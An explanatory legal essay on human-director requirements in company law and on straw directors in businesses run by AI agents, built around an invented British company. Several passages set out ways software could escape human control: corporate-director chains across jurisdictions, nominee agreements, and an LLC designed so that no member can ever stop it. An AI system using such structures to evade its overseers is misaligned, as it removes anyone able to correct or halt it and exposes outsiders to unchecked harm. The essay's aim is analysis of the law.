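# Human-Director Requirements and Straw Directors in Companies Run by Software

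## What is a director, and what is a straw director?

A human-director rule is a provision of company law that requires at least one director, or every director, to be human. Most legal systems have one, according to Board Agenda (2023), a corporate governance magazine. These rules now matter for AI policy because software can do much of the work of running a business. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as ordering goods or signing contracts, without a human directing each step. An AI-run company is one in which AI agents make the day-to-day decisions, whoever its formal directors are. Delaware is considering a law that would let AI agents manage companies, according to Quinn (2026) in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. Argentina also has a bill for AI-run companies, but it still requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited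 liability, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*.

### The company and the people who act for it

A legal person is anything that the law lets own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A company is the most familiar kind. Lawyers call a human being, by contrast, a natural person. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, describes legal personality in *AI and the Law* (2025) as a creation of legal systems, often understood as a bundle of rights and obligations. These can vary. A company, for example, does not have all the rights of a human being. A legal person does not need a mind, since temples in India and a river in New Zealand have a form of legal personality.

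A company is a separate legal person, so its debts are its own. The owners of a limited company usually lose no more than they put in. A creditor whom the company cannot pay will therefore look for a human being who has to answer for what happened, most likely a director.

Lord Hope said in the UK Supreme Court's *Holland v The Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2010) that a company is an artificial entity and can act only through human beings, who must take its decisions and carry them out. Company law divides that work between different people.

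Members own the company. In most companies they are shareholders, who put in capital, receive dividends, and vote on who the directors will be and on a few large matters such as changes to the company's constitution. The directors run the business, not the members in their capacity as members. The government's explanatory notes to the *Companies Act 2006* say that directors' functions are to manage the company's business and to exercise all its powers, a description taken from draft model articles, a standard rulebook that a private company can adopt. Directors usually decide together, as a board, and they owe their duties to the company, not to the member who voted for them. Managers do the daily work of buying, selling and hiring, within limits that the board sets and can change.

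One human may be the sole member, sole director and only manager of a small firm, but the members, directors and managers of a large firm hardly overlap. An AI agent that runs a business takes over the managers' work first, which doesn't change who is listed on the register of directors.

Corporations ordinarily have a board, but a limited liability company (LLC), a form common in the United States, needs neither a board nor directors. Its members can run it themselves or agree to have one or more managers run it, and in many states a manager may itself be a company. An LLC's manager holds an office with powers much like a board's, whereas a corporation's managers work under its board. A rule that mentions only directors may not apply to an LLC at all. The ordinary British "limited company", despite its similar name, counts as a corporation here and must have directors.

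### Who counts as a director

The Companies Act defines a director loosely, as including any person who occupies the position, whatever their title. According to the explanatory notes, this is because the term should cover anyone who exercises real power within the company, particularly over decisions. In *De facto directors and their liabilities*, the Institute of Directors likewise notes that nobody escapes the liabilities of the office simply by failing to register. A director is usually someone the company has validly appointed, but lawyers need several other terms for cases in which someone has only the title or only the power.

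A de facto director acts as a director without a valid appointment. An example is a founder whose term ended years ago but who still chairs the board and signs the accounts as "director". Courts look at what such a person did. In *Holland* the judges drew on an earlier ruling by Mr Justice Millett, under which the claimant must prove that the person carried out functions that only a director could properly perform. Management work below board level is not enough. In a 1996 case described in the judgment, the court held that a consultant who supplied computer and management services was not a director, even though he had negotiated with creditors and done part of a finance director's job.

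A shadow director is a person on whose directions or instructions the appointed directors usually act. An example is a dominant lender who sends the board a list of decisions each week, which the board then adopts. Millett distinguishes a de facto director, who claims to be a director, from a shadow director, who claims not to be one and shelters behind the appointed directors. Professional advice does not by itself make the adviser a shadow director. The legal scholar Witney concludes that it is "actually quite hard" to become one, since it is not enough that the directors seek an outsider's advice.

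A corporate director is a company or other legal person that holds the office of director in another company. In *Holland*, for example, a company called Paycheck Directors was the sole director of 42 trading companies from 1999. Contractors, mostly in information technology, sold their services through these trading companies. English law then allowed this arrangement. A judge had found in 1907 that nothing in the Companies Act of 1862 required a company to have individuals as directors.

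The 42 companies failed owing about £3.5 million in corporation tax. The tax authority pursued Michael Holland, who with his wife directed Paycheck Directors, and argued that he had been a de facto director of all 42. The Supreme Court disagreed by three votes to two. The majority held that Holland had acted throughout as a director of the corporate director, and that the law must attribute his acts to that capacity. Lord Walker, dissenting, thought that a person who takes all the important decisions and sees them carried out is acting as a director. He called the majority's approach "the most arid formalism", according to the UK Supreme Court's own summary. Lord Collins, in the majority, answered that any extension of de facto directorship was for Parliament, which had already acted in 2006 by requiring at least one director to be a natural person. On this view, a human-director rule was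 the remedy for the kind of gap in the law that had defeated the tax authority's claim.

A nominee director is one whom a company appoints to represent or act for someone else. Suppose a venture fund buys a fifth of a young company and one of the fund's partners joins the board. She reads the papers, questions the chief executive, and votes for what she judges best for the company, even when the fund would prefer otherwise. She is a nominee who does a director's full job. Nominees like her are lawful in many places and quite ordinary. Other nominees are professionals who take a seat for a fee, perhaps because the owner lives abroad and wants a local name on the register. They too may do the job properly.

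A straw director is a human who holds the office but leaves its decisions to someone or something else. Suppose a student accepts £200 to become the registered director of his cousin's import business, signs what the cousin sends him and never sees a bank statement. His appointment may be valid, but he is a straw director because he does not do the job. "Nominee" describes how a person joined the board, while "straw" describes how they act once on it, so a director can be either or both. The public register does not show which directors are straw directors. A conscientious director can also become a straw director, with no change of title, simply by no longer reading documents before signing them.

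The cousin who makes the decisions in the student's place is, in law, a shadow director if he stays in the background and a de facto director if he openly acts as a director. Both terms rest on the assumption that the real decision-maker is a person.

### Why software cannot hold the office

Software cannot be a director because it is neither a natural person nor a legal one. English law does not recognise AI as a legal person, and the law firm Trowers & Hamlins reported in June 2026 that Parliament had no proposal before it to change this. Even with legal personality, an AI system could not replace a required human director. It might be able to serve alongside one where the law allows corporate directors, but not where every director must be a natural person. Daeenabi writes in the *Hastings Law Journal* that corporate laws in the United States require a board of humans, and argues that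 corporations should have the option of adding AI directors.

Indian law requires a board of individuals, which bars AI systems from serving as directors. In Bar and Bench's *Can Indian company law accommodate AI directors?*, Jenil Jain, a lawyer in Bombay, argues that this bar is more than an accident of drafting. Jain puts more weight on what a director's duties presuppose than on the requirement itself. Good faith is a state of actual honesty, avoiding a conflict of interest makes sense only for someone with interests of their own, and many offences require a guilty mind. Jain argues that an AI system has none of these for a court to examine.

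A company has no mind either, yet English law accepted companies as directors for most of the twentieth century. Jain's article argues that a company exercises its legal personality through natural persons, as a Hindu deity does in Indian law through a human custodian, so there is always somebody whose honesty a court can test. An AI director would not act through such a person. This is a good answer as far as it goes, but *Holland* shows that a court may find the human and still decline to hold him to account.

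Legislators could create a new kind of legal person. The Law Commission says this might fill gaps in liability, but that developers might also use AI systems as "liability shields". In 2025 it was unsure whether any AI system was advanced enough to justify the change.

One exception is SKAI, an AI system that Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund presented in October 2025 as an independent board member with voting rights, in Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025). The fund's web page, Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, lists SKAI after the human directors, and the government announced its first meeting in the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, which also discusses the legal risks of the appointment, the fund notified the stock exchange that it had elected SKAI as an independent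 director. The state is the fund's only shareholder, and a private company is unlikely to get the same leniency. SKAI also has only one vote among several. In other well-known cases, the AI is not a voting member. Aiden Insight, for example, is a non-voting observer on the board of an Abu Dhabi holding company.

### What software can do without the office

Software can still make the decisions. A board can authorise the use of an AI agent much as it authorises a manager, by fixing a budget and a set of permitted actions, and the company then does business based on what the agent does. In law, the word "agent" means a person who acts for another, with corresponding rights and liabilities. An AI agent is instead a tool, and the legal questions concern the humans and companies that use it.

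In 2026 the AI safety start-up Andon Labs signed the lease of a café in Stockholm and told an AI agent to run it, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). The agent, built on Google's Gemini, had a budget of $21,000 and the power to hire. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it arranged the electricity, advertised for staff, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a café with a handful of employees. Humans kept a larger role at a San Francisco shop that the same firm runs with a different agent. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the agent recommended dismissing a worker who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts, and that people reviewed the decision and carried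 it out. Those people exercised control only if they would have refused a bad recommendation, rather than signing off on whatever the agent proposed.

Software may even supply the director's signature. In the Paycheck companies, staff entered contractors' timesheets into a computer, and accountancy software calculated each dividend. The program then produced a document that purported to be the minute of a directors' meeting, listed those present and carried a copy of Mr Holland's signature. That document was the only authority for the payment. The software applied a fixed formula and had none of the latitude of a present-day AI agent, but it automated the paperwork of a human decision some twenty years ago.

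### An invented company

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example, Pellworth Ltd, a British company that sells household goods online. An AI agent runs the company and makes 2,000 decisions a day. It chooses the stock, sets prices, pays suppliers, answers complaints and agrees terms with couriers. One investor owns all the shares. She wrote the agent's instructions when the company began and has not changed them since.

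Pellworth's only director is a human named Colin Marsh. The company pays him £500 a year to hold the office, and he sits on 300 boards, including Pellworth's. The agent prepares the documents that require a director's signature. Marsh signs them and has never overruled the agent.

Mr Marsh's appointment is valid and his name is on the register, so Pellworth satisfies the rule in the *Companies Act 2006* that every company have at least one director who is a natural person. Mr Marsh is also a straw director, because he leaves his decisions as director to the agent. The agent cannot be a shadow director, since only a person can be one. It is arguable whether the investor is a shadow director, because she has sent Mr Marsh no instructions. Pellworth's compliance leaves open whether requiring a human director puts a human in control.

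## Why should a company run by software need a human director?

Pellworth's owner complied with the law by putting Mr Marsh on the register. Whether that helps anyone depends on what a human director is for. Outsiders might want a director to fill any of four roles, each of which calls for a different kind of person: someone to find and serve with legal papers, someone to punish, someone who exercises judgment over what the company does, or someone who can stop it.

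### Four jobs for a human director

Serving papers on a company means delivering the documents that start a lawsuit in the way the law prescribes. This requires only a person with a name and a fixed address who passes on the documents, and that person need not be a director. American states require companies formed elsewhere to name a resident agent for this purpose, according to the legal scholar LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). Software might even manage its own defence. Bayern's *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) suggests that the founder of a software-run company could keep a lawyer on retainer with power only to respond to lawsuits, since a company that ignores a claim may lose by default. One advantage of a human director over a mailing address is that an investigator can ask him who hired him.

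Punishment deters only people with something to lose. A director who owns a house may fear a claim for damages, but one with £3,000 in the bank is judgment-proof, meaning that he has too little wealth to pay what a court might award. Damages are unlikely to deter him, though he may still fear prison. The threat of punishment prevents harm only if the person who fears it can change what the company does. Suppose Pellworth's agent stocks a heater that catches fire. Punishing Mr Marsh may satisfy the buyer, and Mr Marsh may then resign or ask for more than £500 a year, but the agent will still choose heaters in the same way.

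The threat of liability also weakens if someone else agrees to pay. Swiss directors who properly delegate management to other people are liable only for how carefully they choose, instruct and monitor those people. Bayern, Burri and colleagues (2017), in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, warn that Swiss courts might refuse this protection to directors who delegate to software, and might treat the software's decisions as the directors' own. The shareholders could respond by promising to cover any claim against the director, who would then have much less reason to care what the software did.

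Exercising judgment is harder to arrange. The director needs time, information, some knowledge of the business, and the independence to disagree. In *AI Judgment Rules*, the law professor Langenbucher (2024) argues that using AI unsettles what it means for a board to own a decision, because reflection, critical dialogue and review no longer look the way human decision-makers are used to. The trouble is greatest with "black box" systems, whose reasons nobody can inspect. Langenbucher thinks that the enhanced duties of boards that take expert advice do not capture the difference between such a system and an outside expert, though lawmakers might see the two as alike. She also warns that tight regulation would deprive boards of a powerful tool.

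Stopping the company requires the authority to suspend the agent and access to the accounts and systems through which it acts. These matter more than business judgment, because even an experienced adviser could not stop it without the passwords, and a technician with authority and access would not need to know anything about household goods. As sole director, Mr Marsh could withdraw the agent's authority on paper. But if he does not know where the software runs or how to block its payments, Pellworth will go on trading for a while, and the investor, who owns all the shares, can replace him with someone more obliging. Bayern and colleagues suggest that the programmer who maintains an AI system may be the only person with real influence over it, and point out that company law contains few or no rules about programmers.

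Mr Marsh therefore does one of the four jobs well, since a claimant can find and serve him. He can take some of the blame, depending on his wealth and on who has promised to pay his bills. He exercises no judgment over Pellworth's business and is in no position to stop it.

LoPucki examined the laws of eight jurisdictions outside the United States and found that five required a company or other body controlled by artificial entities to have humans act for it. He concluded that, except in Switzerland and China, these requirements seemed meant to provide a human to hold accountable rather than to give that human any independent control. In India, for instance, companies that form a limited liability partnership must designate human partners. The statute makes those humans responsible for filings and other compliance, and liable for the partnership's penalties, but gives them no say in running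 the business.

### Is a company without a human more dangerous?

In earlier work, which LoPucki quotes, Bayern argued that putting software in charge of a company lets the software do little that it could not already do "with a single willing collaborator". Companies own most AI systems, and the humans who control those companies can hand the software as many decisions as they like. If they hand over all of them, the company behaves just as it would with no human in it. Bayern also argues that some American statutes allow an LLC to exist with no members at all, a reading that the lawyer Matthew Scherer disputes. According to the American Law Institute's *Autonomous Organizations*, Bayern's 2021 book holds that software-run companies are less frightening than they sound and could be useful.

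If Bayern is right about the willing collaborator, a human-director rule achieves nothing when the human is content to be passive. LoPucki's reply is the most developed case for wanting a human in charge. He writes about "algorithmic entities", his term for companies and other legal bodies controlled by software that makes decisions without human participation and that humans can no longer modify. He thinks they are more dangerous than human-controlled companies for three reasons.

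Companies run by software could be more ruthless than those run by humans, because even an unscrupulous human has limits, while software may operate without regard for the people it hurts. They would be harder to deter, because they would have no human controller for a government to threaten with prison or for friends, relatives and colleagues to pressure. They could also multiply, because software takes moments to copy, and LoPucki found that some jurisdictions would form a company within an hour and that others charged as little as $70. Somebody who wants to copy a human-controlled company has to recruit and motivate another human or reuse the same one, and reusing the same one gives a court a reason to disregard the companies' separateness.

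LoPucki also argues that the person who launches such a company may give it a broad goal, such as maximising financial return, and leave the software to choose the means. If the software then arranges a crime, prosecutors may be unable to prove that this person intended it. Requiring a human director might leave somebody to answer for the crime, but prosecutors would have much the same problem proving intent if the director knew nothing about it.

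These are good reasons for having a human who makes decisions, but much weaker reasons for having Mr Marsh, whose conscience cannot stop an order he never reads. The point about copying is a little stronger, because each new company still has to find a director, even a passive one, though a man with 300 boards shows how small that obstacle can be. LoPucki also notes that anyone who hides software behind a hired human shareholder risks that the human might disobey, or might discover the arrangement and reveal it. The same is true of a hired director, so even a weak rule puts a possible witness inside the company.

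Arbel et al. (2026) would make the human an owner instead of a director. They propose a new kind of legal entity, the A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run, so that every action of the AI could be traced to a human owner. The A-corp would also own the resources that its AI systems need to achieve their goals, which would give the systems in control strong incentives to share that control only with others that have the same goals. They predict that A-corps would become stable entities with coherent aims and would respond rationally to legal liability. If so, the law can deter an AI-run company through financial penalties on the company itself, and has less need for a human director who fears personal liability.

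This is a theoretical argument, and it contradicts LoPucki less than it seems to. He writes that nobody can deter an algorithmic entity from its goals, but he distinguishes the goals from "particular means of achieving them". The goal of Pellworth's agent is to make money from household goods. If it correctly estimates the penalties for selling dangerous heaters, and they exceed the profit, it has a reason to sell different heaters. An agent programmed to cause harm has no such reason. Liability is also a weaker deterrent when the company has few assets, since companies can be judgment-proof too.

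Robert Rhee, a law professor at the University of Florida, bases his argument on duty instead of deterrence. He thinks nothing should operate a business firm unless the law can subject it to duty and accountability. He writes in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* that an AI manager that could not fulfil a manager's core legal duty is a "nonstarter". In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, Rhee (2025) imagines a future AI with self-awareness, agency and an intelligence of its own. The law could grant it personhood, as it once did for companies, and it could then serve as a director. Rhee thinks this would be desirable only if the AI created more value as a manager than as a tool.

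Even then, Rhee would keep the human requirement for corporations and allow AI managers only in private, noncorporate firms. American law already draws a similar line by letting a company manage an LLC but not sit on a corporation's board. Rhee defends the line because corporations are the more consequential businesses and can do more harm to everyone else. He comes closest among these scholars to endorsing the rule as it stands. But legal form is only a rough guide to harm. If a business like Pellworth were an American LLC, it could sell the same heaters to the same customers without a human director.

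### Does the requirement make boards worse?

Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson, two American company-law scholars, attacked the requirement before AI directors were much discussed. Henderson and Bainbridge (2013), in *Boards-R-Us*, proposed that a firm specialising in board services should be able to act as a company's board, much as an accounting firm acts as its auditor. Bainbridge (2018), in *Rethinking the Board of Directors*, asked, "why does the law require governance to be delivered through natural persons?"

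Bainbridge and Henderson argue that individual directors are badly suited to being held responsible. Most are part-time outsiders, "amateurs without deep pockets", who face enormous potential liability for what the board decides. Courts may be more willing to impose liability on a firm serving as the board than on an individual, which would give directors' duties more force. A firm would also have a reputation to protect across all its clients, and investors could judge its performance more easily. On this argument, requiring human directors is harmful because it excludes the kind of director that would be easiest to punish and best equipped to exercise judgment.

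The argument is strong if the firm has capital and qualified staff. But whoever sets up a board firm decides how much of each to provide, and a firm with £100 in the bank is no better a defendant than Mr Marsh. The proposal also does not settle who makes the firm's decisions. If its employees approve whatever their clients' software recommends, the clients have replaced a human straw director with a corporate one. Henderson and Bainbridge do not claim that their reform would shift power in any particular direction, and say that a board firm could be used to strengthen managers as well as shareholders.

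In a 2025 note, Daeenabi extends the case against the human-director requirement to AI. Daeenabi argues that AI directors can be beneficial in ways that human directors cannot, that the usual justifications for requiring humans fail, and that many of the reasons for the rule are historical. Daeenabi also appeals to freedom of contract, which American business law generally favours, and describes the amendments needed to allow AI directors as quite simple.

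Freedom of contract is a persuasive argument between shareholders and managers, who have agreed to deal with each other, but less so for a family whose house burns down because of a heater. LoPucki argues that permissive company law would matter less if it affected only a company's officers, directors and shareholders, since they are all volunteers. But it also affects creditors who never agreed to the risk, and it determines how much the police can find out.

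Armour and Eidenmüller (2020) raise a similar concern in *Self-Driving Corporations?*. They argue that the growing use of AI implies a shift from treating company law as mainly private, a way of helping people do business together, to treating it as public regulation. If machines replaced human directors, the law would have to address a new problem, which they call "algorithmic failure", meaning unlawful acts by an algorithm that may do severe physical or financial harm to outsiders. They expect the debate to centre on how companies set their goals. In Pellworth's case, the goals come from the instructions that the investor wrote at the start. Mr Marsh had no part in those instructions and may never have seen them, and a rule about who sits on the board does not regulate them.

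### Can a company get round the rule?

LoPucki wants humans in control but doubts that laws requiring human directors will achieve this. His first reason is that software can hire people to follow its orders. It cannot own shares, but it can control a company that does, and that company can elect human directors, tell them what to do and replace any who refuse. The law almost everywhere forbids directors to take such orders, but LoPucki thinks the power to dismiss them matters more in practice. He cites a standard nominee agreement in which the director agrees to act only on the owner's express written instructions and to resign within seven days of being asked.

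LoPucki believes that respectable people would also serve on a board controlled by software. He points to Facebook, where prominent businesspeople sat on the board even though, when he wrote, Mark Zuckerberg held 55.9% of the votes and could have removed any director without notice. The comparison is not very convincing, because Facebook's directors knew who their controlling shareholder was and could form a view of him. LoPucki also predicts that algorithmic entities will turn to crime and acquire a bad name. He accepts that software could conceal its control of an American public company only by committing securities fraud, but small private companies like Pellworth attract no comparable scrutiny.

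Bayern, Burri and colleagues thought that Britain's requirement of at least one human director prevents software from having sole control of a company. LoPucki replies that the software could appoint two companies as additional directors and have them outvote the human. This works only while the law allows companies to serve as directors alongside a human. Pellworth does not need to outvote Mr Marsh, because he agrees to everything.

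Members of an LLC can write almost any rules they like, and Bayern shows how a determined lawyer could use that freedom to keep them from controlling the company. He imagines an LLC that software runs under its operating agreement, with 1,000 members picked largely at random and each paid a nominal sum to join. Any new business decision or change to the agreement requires the consent of 990 members, but 20 have accepted a further payment to vote no every time. At most 980 can ever consent, so none of the human members can stop the company. Bayern contrasts this with an LLC that keeps a single founder as its only member, which he calls fragile because the founder could rewrite the agreement at any time. That power is desirable to anyone who wants a human to be able to stop the company.

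Software can end up making a company's decisions without a scheme of this kind if the director gets used to agreeing with it, which can happen to a diligent director as easily as to a hired one. Bayern and colleagues observe that directors who find an AI system useful may consult it more often, then cite its advice to justify their decisions, until "reference" to the system becomes "deference". They compare such directors to a driver who cannot be relied on to intervene when a self-driving car is in danger.

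LoPucki's other reason for pessimism is that companies can choose their law. A business can register in one place and trade in another, and the law where it is registered still decides who must manage it. Governments earn fees from registrations, and in the mid-2000s these fees made up more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue. LoPucki argues that the jurisdiction with the fewest restrictions will win the competition for registrations, so a legislature that insists on human control will mostly drive companies to register elsewhere. Armour and Eidenmüller also think that this competition weakens lawmakers' ability to respond. For Bayern's purposes, one permissive American state is enough, because the other states will not interfere in the internal affairs of a company formed there.

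LoPucki's own findings suggest that the competition has not gone as far as his argument implies. The eight foreign legal systems he studied were generally less accommodating of algorithmic entities than American law, and most required a human in some role. Germany, one of the eight, did not compete to register foreign businesses. He also concedes that a government can seize a foreign company's local assets or require the company to follow local rules if it wants to trade there. Governments have mostly chosen not to. His claim that human-controller rules are futile is therefore largely a prediction about politics, and a country willing to lose some business could prove it wrong.

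Some governments are less free than others to impose a human-director requirement on companies formed elsewhere. An American state may not impose conditions that interfere with interstate commerce. In the European Union, the Court of Justice held in *Centros* (1999) that Denmark could not refuse to register a branch of a company formed in Britain, then a member state, even though the company did no business in Britain and its owners had formed it there to avoid Denmark's stricter rules on share capital. LoPucki reads the decision as allowing a business to incorporate anywhere in the Union and be subject only to the company law of that place. On that reading, a member state that requires human directors cannot impose the requirement on a company formed in a member state that does not.

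## Which laws require a human director?

How much a founder gains by registering a company elsewhere depends on what the law there requires of its board. Some laws require every director to be human, and some of these also require at least one director to live in the country. Others require only one human director, or none.

### Four types of rule

Delaware's rule for corporations is among the strictest. Section 141(b) of the state's *General Corporation Law* requires a board of one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person". German law is equally strict for both of the country's main kinds of company. In a stock corporation, the form that many large businesses use, the *AktG* allows only "a natural person having legal capacity without any restrictions" on the management board. For the GmbH, the usual private company, *§ 6 Directors* allows "only a natural person of full legal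 capacity" to be a director.

South African law reaches the same result less directly. In *Law (net yet) on side of robots in the boardroom*, the lawyer Ian Jacobsberg explains that the Companies Act of 2008 does not expressly require a director to be a person. The Act makes juristic persons, such as companies and trusts, ineligible, and it gives directors rights and duties that only a person can have, so Jacobsberg infers that only humans qualify. If a legislature ever made AI systems a new kind of legal person, the word "natural" would still exclude them in Delaware, but a South African court would have to decide whether they were juristic persons, which Jacobsberg describes as associations of persons that the law recognises.

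Section 155 of Britain's *Companies Act 2006* requires a company to have "at least one director who is a natural person". The other directors may be any legal person, including a company or a firm, according to the Act's explanatory notes. The human may also be a director by virtue of another office, and the notes give the example of the Archbishop of Canterbury, who is a corporation sole. A corporation sole is an office that the law treats as a legal person and that one human holds at a time. Parliament has since legislated to restrict corporate directors, but section 155 is still the basic rule.

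Hong Kong has two rules, depending on the kind of company. Section 457 of its *Companies Ordinance* uses the same words as the British section to require at least one human director, but it covers only private companies outside any group that includes a listed company. A small online shop, for example, could have a corporate director as long as it also had a human one. Public companies, private companies in a listed group and companies limited by guarantee may not have a company as a director at all, and any such appointment is void. This stricter rule covers the businesses in which the public is most likely to have invested.

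In Singapore, New Zealand, Australia and India, every director must be human and at least one must live in the country. Section 145 of Singapore's *Companies Act 1967* bars anyone "other than a natural person" from being a director and requires at least one director "who is ordinarily resident in Singapore". Under New Zealand's *Companies Act 1993*, "a person that is not a natural person cannot be a director", and since May 2015 at least one director has had to meet a residence test.

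Australian law allows a company to appoint only "an individual who is at least 18" as a director, according to the statute on AustLII, a free legal database. One director of a proprietary company, the usual private form, and two directors of a public company must ordinarily live in Australia, according to ACC's *Directors' Duties in Australia* (2025). An Indian company's board must consist of "individuals as directors", according to the statutory text in the Indian Income Tax Department's *Company to have Board of Directors* (2013). Jain's article in Bar and Bench adds that at least one of them must be resident in India for 182 days.

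A director can sometimes meet a residency requirement without living in the country. The New Zealand Companies Office's *Who can be a director* explains that someone present in New Zealand for more than 183 days in a 12-month period will usually meet its requirement. A director can also meet it by living in an "enforcement country" and being a director of a company formed there. Australia is one, according to the New Zealand law firm Parry Field. A woman in Sydney who directs an Australian company could therefore be the only director of a New Zealand company that she has never visited.

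Jeffrey Siow, Singapore's Second Minister for Finance, said in a parliamentary answer that the country's residence rule for directors ensures that regulators can hold at least one person in Singapore accountable for a company's statutory obligations (Ministry of Finance, *Recourse Available for Resident Nominee Directors Unable to Exit Directorships*, 2026). The rule suits that purpose because officials can find a local director and local courts can punish one, but living nearby does not help a director understand the business.

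The British Virgin Islands' *BVI Business Companies Act 2004* requires a company to have "one or more directors" but does not require any of them to be human. The Act bars minors, undischarged bankrupts and certain people disqualified under insolvency law from serving as directors, but not companies. It also provides for when "a director that is not an individual" ceases to exist. Directors do not have to live in the islands, according to a guide on the legal commentary website Mondaq.

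American LLCs, which need no directors, also fall into this group. A founder can avoid Delaware's rule for corporations by forming an LLC there instead.

Some laws require more than one human. An Indian private company normally needs two directors and a public company three. Australian public companies also need three. In Germany, a stock corporation with share capital above €3 million needs two people on its management board unless its by-laws provide for one. A second director might notice that the first has stopped reading what he signs, but a founder who can hire one straw director can usually hire another.

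### What happens when a company breaks the rule

The penalties differ more than the rules do. In Hong Kong, the registrar may direct a company without a human director to appoint one, and must give it between one and three months to do so. If the company ignores the direction, the company and every responsible person in it commit an offence, and each faces a fine of HK$100,000, plus HK$2,000 for each day the offence continues, according to the Hong Kong Companies Registry's *Corporate Directorship*.

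Singapore puts more pressure on the owners. The registrar may direct the members to appoint a resident director, and those who fail to do so face small fines of up to S$2,000 and then S$1,000 a day. Members risk more if the company trades for more than six months without a resident director, because any member who knows this loses limited liability for all the debts it takes on after that point. An investor in a business like Pellworth would therefore have a strong reason to keep a resident director in place, but the rules would not push the investor to choose someone competent.

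Singapore also treats a director's resignation as invalid if it would leave the company without a resident director. Siow accepted that a director can get stuck when foreign owners stop answering, but pointed out that such a director may ask a court to wind the company up. Winding up would stop the company, but it is slow and drastic, and a director who knew that the software was doing harm would want something quicker.

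Elsewhere a court can appoint a missing director. In New Zealand a shareholder or creditor may ask a court to appoint a director if the company has none and cannot practicably appoint one under its own constitution. A German court may appoint a missing member of the management board in urgent cases. These powers help an unpaid supplier who can find nobody to deal with, but the supplier has to know that the company lacks a director and pay for the application.

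A breach does not usually invalidate the company's transactions. Hong Kong and New Zealand both uphold a person's acts as a director even if the appointment was defective or the person was not qualified. This protects customers and suppliers, who cannot be expected to check every appointment. It also means a company with an improperly appointed director can keep trading until someone enforces the rule.

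### What the rules leave out

Most of these provisions cover only who may be a director. They exclude children and bankrupts, and Germany also imposes a five-year ban on people convicted of certain financial crimes. None of them requires a director to know anything about the business or to spend a minimum number of hours on it. They also don't limit how many other boards a director may join, although a few countries set a limit separately. Mr Marsh, who sits on 300 boards, is eligible in Britain and would also be eligible in Delaware.

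They also let most boards delegate the work of managing the company. A Delaware corporation's business must be managed "by or under the direction of" its board, so the directors need not manage it themselves. The certificate of incorporation, the corporation's founding document, may go further and give the board's powers to some other "person or persons". That phrase omits the word "natural", which appears in the next subsection. Software could not receive the powers under this wording because it is not a person of any kind, but a company might be able to.

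Serving as a director can take very little time. Delaware directors may act without a meeting if they all consent in writing or electronically. They may consent up to 60 days before the decision takes effect, and may make the timing depend on an event. A sole director could therefore approve a large purchase by email on 1 August, to take effect when the supplier's price falls, if that happens within 60 days. This is a sensible convenience for a director who has thought about the purchase, but a director who hasn't can use it just as easily.

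German law is more specific about who decides. The management board of a stock corporation must manage the company "on its own responsibility". A separate supervisory board appoints the management board's members for up to five years at a time and may dismiss them early only for grave cause, such as gross dereliction of duty. By contrast, holders of a majority of a Delaware corporation's shares can usually remove a director without giving a reason.

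A German director who refuses to approve what the software proposes is therefore harder to replace than Mr Marsh. However, a shareholder vote of no confidence also counts as grave cause for removing him, unless the shareholders' grounds are manifestly irrelevant. The law also makes the board responsible without any check that it uses its own judgment, so a German straw director could still approve everything the software proposes.

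An all-human board can also give software a formal say. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment fund, announced that it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board. According to Jacobsberg, the program's views on investments were to carry as much weight as those of the human directors. Jain reports that the fund's managing partner would not invest without the program's approval, so VITAL had a veto in practice, whatever its legal status.

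Jacobsberg thinks a South African company could achieve something similar through its constitution or a shareholders' agreement. Either could require the board to consult an AI system before certain decisions or whenever the directors were deadlocked. He adds that the directors would still have to inform themselves and use their own judgment. That obligation comes from their duties as directors, not from the rule that they must be human.

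### A chain of companies

When companies can serve as directors, there can be several companies between a business and the nearest human. Suppose company A, which sells heaters, is registered in the same place as companies B and C. Whether A can appoint B as a director, and B can appoint C, depends on the type of rule that place has.

| Type of rule | Where it applies | May B be a director of A? | Who else must be on A's board? |
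|---|---|---|---|
| Every director human | Delaware corporations, Germany, South Africa | No | At least one human |
| At least one human | United Kingdom, most private companies in Hong Kong | Yes | At least one human |
| Every director human, at least one resident | Singapore, New Zealand, Australia, India | No | At least one human who meets the residence test |
| No human required | British Virgin Islands; LLCs in many American states, where B would be the manager | Yes | Nobody |

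The chain does not work in Delaware, because A cannot appoint B as its director. Each of the three companies needs a human director, but Delaware's rule does not stop the same person from serving as director of all three.

Section 155 allows the chain in Britain, but each of the three companies must have at least one human director. Mr Marsh could again be that director in all three. A's board would then consist of Mr Marsh and B, B's board of Mr Marsh and C, and C's board of Mr Marsh alone. On paper he would control every vote in the chain. If he signs whatever an AI agent prepares, adding B and C produces two more sets of signatures without adding any human judgment.

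Singapore's residence rule would stop the chain at the same point as Delaware law. A could not appoint B as a director, and at least one of the humans on A's board would have to live in Singapore. B might still choose that human. When the law changed in 1967, some companies had constitutions that made another company a director, and section 145 treats those clauses as allowing the other company to appoint a human director instead. B can have similar influence in any country if it owns enough of A's shares to elect the board.

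In the British Virgin Islands, companies A, B and C could serve as one another's directors without any human director. Each company must have a director, but the Act's list of disqualifications would not stop B from being A's only director, C from being B's, and A from being C's. The Act treats anyone who manages a company without a director as its director, but that provision would not apply here because each company has one. Humans would presumably still sign documents for the three companies, but none would need to be a director. A registered agent, the local representative who appoints a new company's first directors, might well refuse to set up such an arrangement.

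A chain that crosses borders is more practical. Suppose A is British, and B and C are registered in the British Virgin Islands. Section 155 requires A to have one human director but doesn't apply to B or C. If A appoints B and C to its board, they can outvote the human, as LoPucki warned, and neither needs a human on its own board.

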